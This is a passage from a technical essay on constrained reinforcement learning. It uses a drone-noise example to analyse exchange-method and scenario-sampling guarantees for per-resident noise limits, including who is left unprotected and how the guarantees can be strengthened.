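*Exchange Policy Optimization Algorithm for Semi-Infinite Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the neural-network version of SI-CPO still broke some limits in a similar ship task. The paper's algorithm, EPO, keeps a list of constraints. It adds any constraint that the current policy breaks by more than ε, updates the policy, and then drops every constraint whose multiplier is zero, so the list stays short. The list rarely exceeded 10 constraints in the ship task and had about five in a task where an aircraft must spray every point of a field with enough pesticide.

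In the spraying task, a different algorithm with a fixed grid of 10,000 constraints still left parts of the field short of pesticide. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the gaps between grid points. But judging by how sharply the required dose varies, a policy that met all 10,000 constraints could fall short between grid points by only about 0.06 units, less than the tolerance of 0.1 that EPO used. Any larger shortfall probably came from the algorithm used on the grid.

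They also proved a bound on the number of rounds that contains neither m nor p:

2G²(R_max − R\*)/(με²)

R_max is the best reward without the constraints, and R\* is the best reward with them. G bounds how fast any cost changes as the policy's parameters change, and μ measures how sharply the Lagrangian curves around its optimum. Each new constraint forces the parameters to move by at least ε/G, and because of the curvature, each move reduces the reward by at least με²/(2G²). The total loss can't exceed R_max − R\*, so the moves must eventually end. If G = μ = 1 and R_max − R\* = 20, the bound is about 4,900 rounds at ε = 0.09.

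The curvature assumption is strong. In the earlier example with three regions, all policies have the same Lagrangian value at the correct multipliers, so μ is zero and the bound is infinite. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also assume that the algorithm solves each small problem exactly. Even with exact solutions, EPO can certify a policy only if its search finds any violation that exists.

### Enforcing the limits of a random sample

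The scenario approach reduces the number of constraints by sampling them. Calafiore and Campi (2004), in *Uncertain convex programs*, draw N constraints at random from a large or infinite set, find the best solution that satisfies those N, and bound the fraction of all constraints that it violates. If the problem has d unknowns, the expected fraction is at most

d/(N + 1)

The proof uses support constraints, the constraints whose removal would change the solution. A convex problem with d unknowns has at most d of them. Suppose the operator draws N + 1 residents and sets one aside at random. If the policy computed from the other N residents' limits breaks the limit of the resident set aside, then adding that limit would change the policy, so it is a support constraint in the problem with all N + 1 limits. At most d of those limits are support constraints, so the chance that the policy breaks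 the left-out resident's limit is at most d/(N + 1).

Let η now stand for the fraction of people whose limits the policy may break. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that this fraction exceeds η with probability at most

Σ C(N,i) · ηⁱ · (1−η)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, d−1

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. This is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N flips of a coin that lands heads with probability η. The bound can't be improved in general, because it is exact for problems that always have d support constraints. *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024) gives a simpler sufficient sample size:

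N ≥ (2/η) · (d + ln(1/δ))

Both formulas depend on d but not on the size of the population. For the drone, d is 18,000, the number of unknowns that the flow equations leave free, or at most 100 if noise depends only on the drone's zone. The table uses Campi and Garatti's formula with δ = 0.05.

| Fraction unprotected, η | Sample needed if d = 100 | Sample needed if d = 18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,160 | 182,000 |
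| 5% | 2,330 | 364,000 |
| 1% | 11,700 | 1.8 million |

Sampling is pointless for a town of 10,000 in the last column, because every sample size there exceeds the population. Even with d = 100, protecting 99% of residents would require a sample of more than 10,000 people.

These formulas assume independent draws, which could pick the same resident twice. Drawing different people from a finite town is more efficient, since everyone in the sample is protected. Gärtner, Lengler and Szedlák (2016), in *Random Sampling with Removal*, state the corresponding result: with n residents and r of them in the sample, the expected number of broken limits is at most

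d · (n − r)/(r + 1)

With d = 100, a sample of 1,000 of the 10,000 residents leaves at most about 900 unprotected on average, and a sample of 5,000 leaves at most about 100. Only n − r people are outside the sample, so the bound is informative only if the sample has at least d people. With d = 18,000, no sample from a town of 10,000 is large enough. In a city of a million, the operator would have to sample about 643,000 people to guarantee that at most 1% are unprotected on average.

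Constraint sampling also has a history in Markov decision processes, though for a different purpose. de Farias and Van Roy (2004), in *On Constraint Sampling in the Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, approximate the value of each state by a weighted sum of a few chosen functions. The weights are the unknowns of a linear program that has one constraint for each state-action pair, which can be far too many to list. They proved that a sample of

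(4/η) · (d · ln(12/η) + ln(2/δ))

constraints is enough. For d = 100 and η = δ = 0.05, this is about 44,000, compared with 2,330 in the table. In return, the guarantee covers every solution that satisfies the sampled constraints, not just the best one, so an operator could stop the solver early or choose a policy for other reasons.

In their problem, a broken constraint means an inaccurate value estimate for some state, whereas with per-person constraints it means that somebody hears too much noise. To show that a few inaccurate estimates do little harm, they assume that the sampling probabilities reflect how often the best policy visits each state, which nobody knows beforehand. They call this assumption a major weakness of their result.

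### Who the remaining one per cent are

A drone policy that protects 99% of 10,000 residents leaves up to 100 above their limits, and these are the same people on every sortie until someone changes the policy. In control engineering, where the scenario approach is common, η usually has a milder meaning. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes using the approach against random disturbances, where each scenario is one possible course of events. A controller that fails in 1% of scenarios fails only occasionally, though the risk recurs on every run.

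Nobody can name these people before the draw, but people in unusual situations are more likely to be among them. Suppose the operator samples 1,000 of the 10,000 residents. In a zone of 100 people who hear the same noise and have the same limit, everyone is protected if the sample includes any one of them. The chance that it misses them all is less than 1 in 30,000. A resident whose exposure is unlike anyone else's is guaranteed protection only if she is in the sample herself, and she has a 90% chance of being left out.

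The bound also doesn't restrict how far a limit is exceeded. If a resident lives alone in her zone and isn't in the sample, the linear program treats the zone as empty. In the town where the drone must hover somewhere for 20 steps, an empty zone is the best place for the noise. She could therefore hear 20 units per sortie, and the operator would correctly report only one broken limit.

Calafiore and Campi give a more extreme example, in which the task is to make a number x as small as possible. One constraint in a million requires x to be at least a million, and all the others require only that x isn't negative. The smallest x that satisfies every constraint is a million, but ignoring the rare one lowers it to zero. They present this as an advantage of allowing a few violations, which is reasonable if the rare constraint represents an unlikely event. If it represents a person, the entire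 reduction in x comes from violating that person's constraint.

Operators may also want to drop the sampled residents whose limits reduce reward the most. Gärtner and colleagues found that when k limits are removed from the sample by any fixed rule, their bound on the number of broken limits grows by a factor of about log n + k. Dropping 10 residents in a town of n = 10,000 could therefore raise the bound about 19-fold, ignoring constants.

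### Repairing the guarantee

Some of these weaknesses are easy to fix. Once the operator has chosen a policy, they can test it on a fresh random sample, whose required size doesn't depend on d. If 299 newly drawn residents are all within their limits, the operator can be 95% confident that the policy breaks fewer than 1% of limits. With one phone call per sortie, measuring the noise of 299 residents to within 0.09 units would take about 70 million calls, compared with 3.2 billion for the whole town. If the test finds violations, the operator can estimate their share with Hoeffding's inequality, as Calafiore and Campi suggest. As with the coins, 738 residents give an estimate within 5 percentage points.

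The number of unprotected people may also be much lower than the bound suggests. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) describes *wait-and-judge* methods, which count the support constraints after solving the problem and base the guarantee on that number instead of d. If only 10 residents' limits typically shape the drone's policy, a sample of 1,000 leaves about 90 people unprotected on average instead of 900.

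Neither method limits how much noise an unprotected resident hears. *Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* derives an upper bound on the largest excess and relates it to the probability of a violation. In the town, the operator can guarantee a limit by adding 100 constraints, one for each zone, that allow the drone at most one expected step per sortie over that zone. A resident then hears at most 1 unit from her own zone and 0.3 from each of up to four neighbouring ones, or 2.2 units in total. This limit protects everyone, including residents the operator doesn't know about. The operator can also include hospital patients and other vulnerable residents in every sample instead of leaving their protection to chance.

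To protect every resident, the operator has to check the policy for all of them, add the limits it breaks and solve the problem again, as in the exchange method. De Farias and Van Roy point to an algorithm by Clarkson that combines repeated sampling with such checks and solves a linear program exactly. Its expected running time grows with the number of constraints, which rules it out for their very large problems but not for a list of 10,000 people.

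In that case, sampling only speeds up the computation, and every resident keeps her own limit. But an operator who can phone only one resident per sortie would still need all 3.2 billion calls to find everyone the sample missed.
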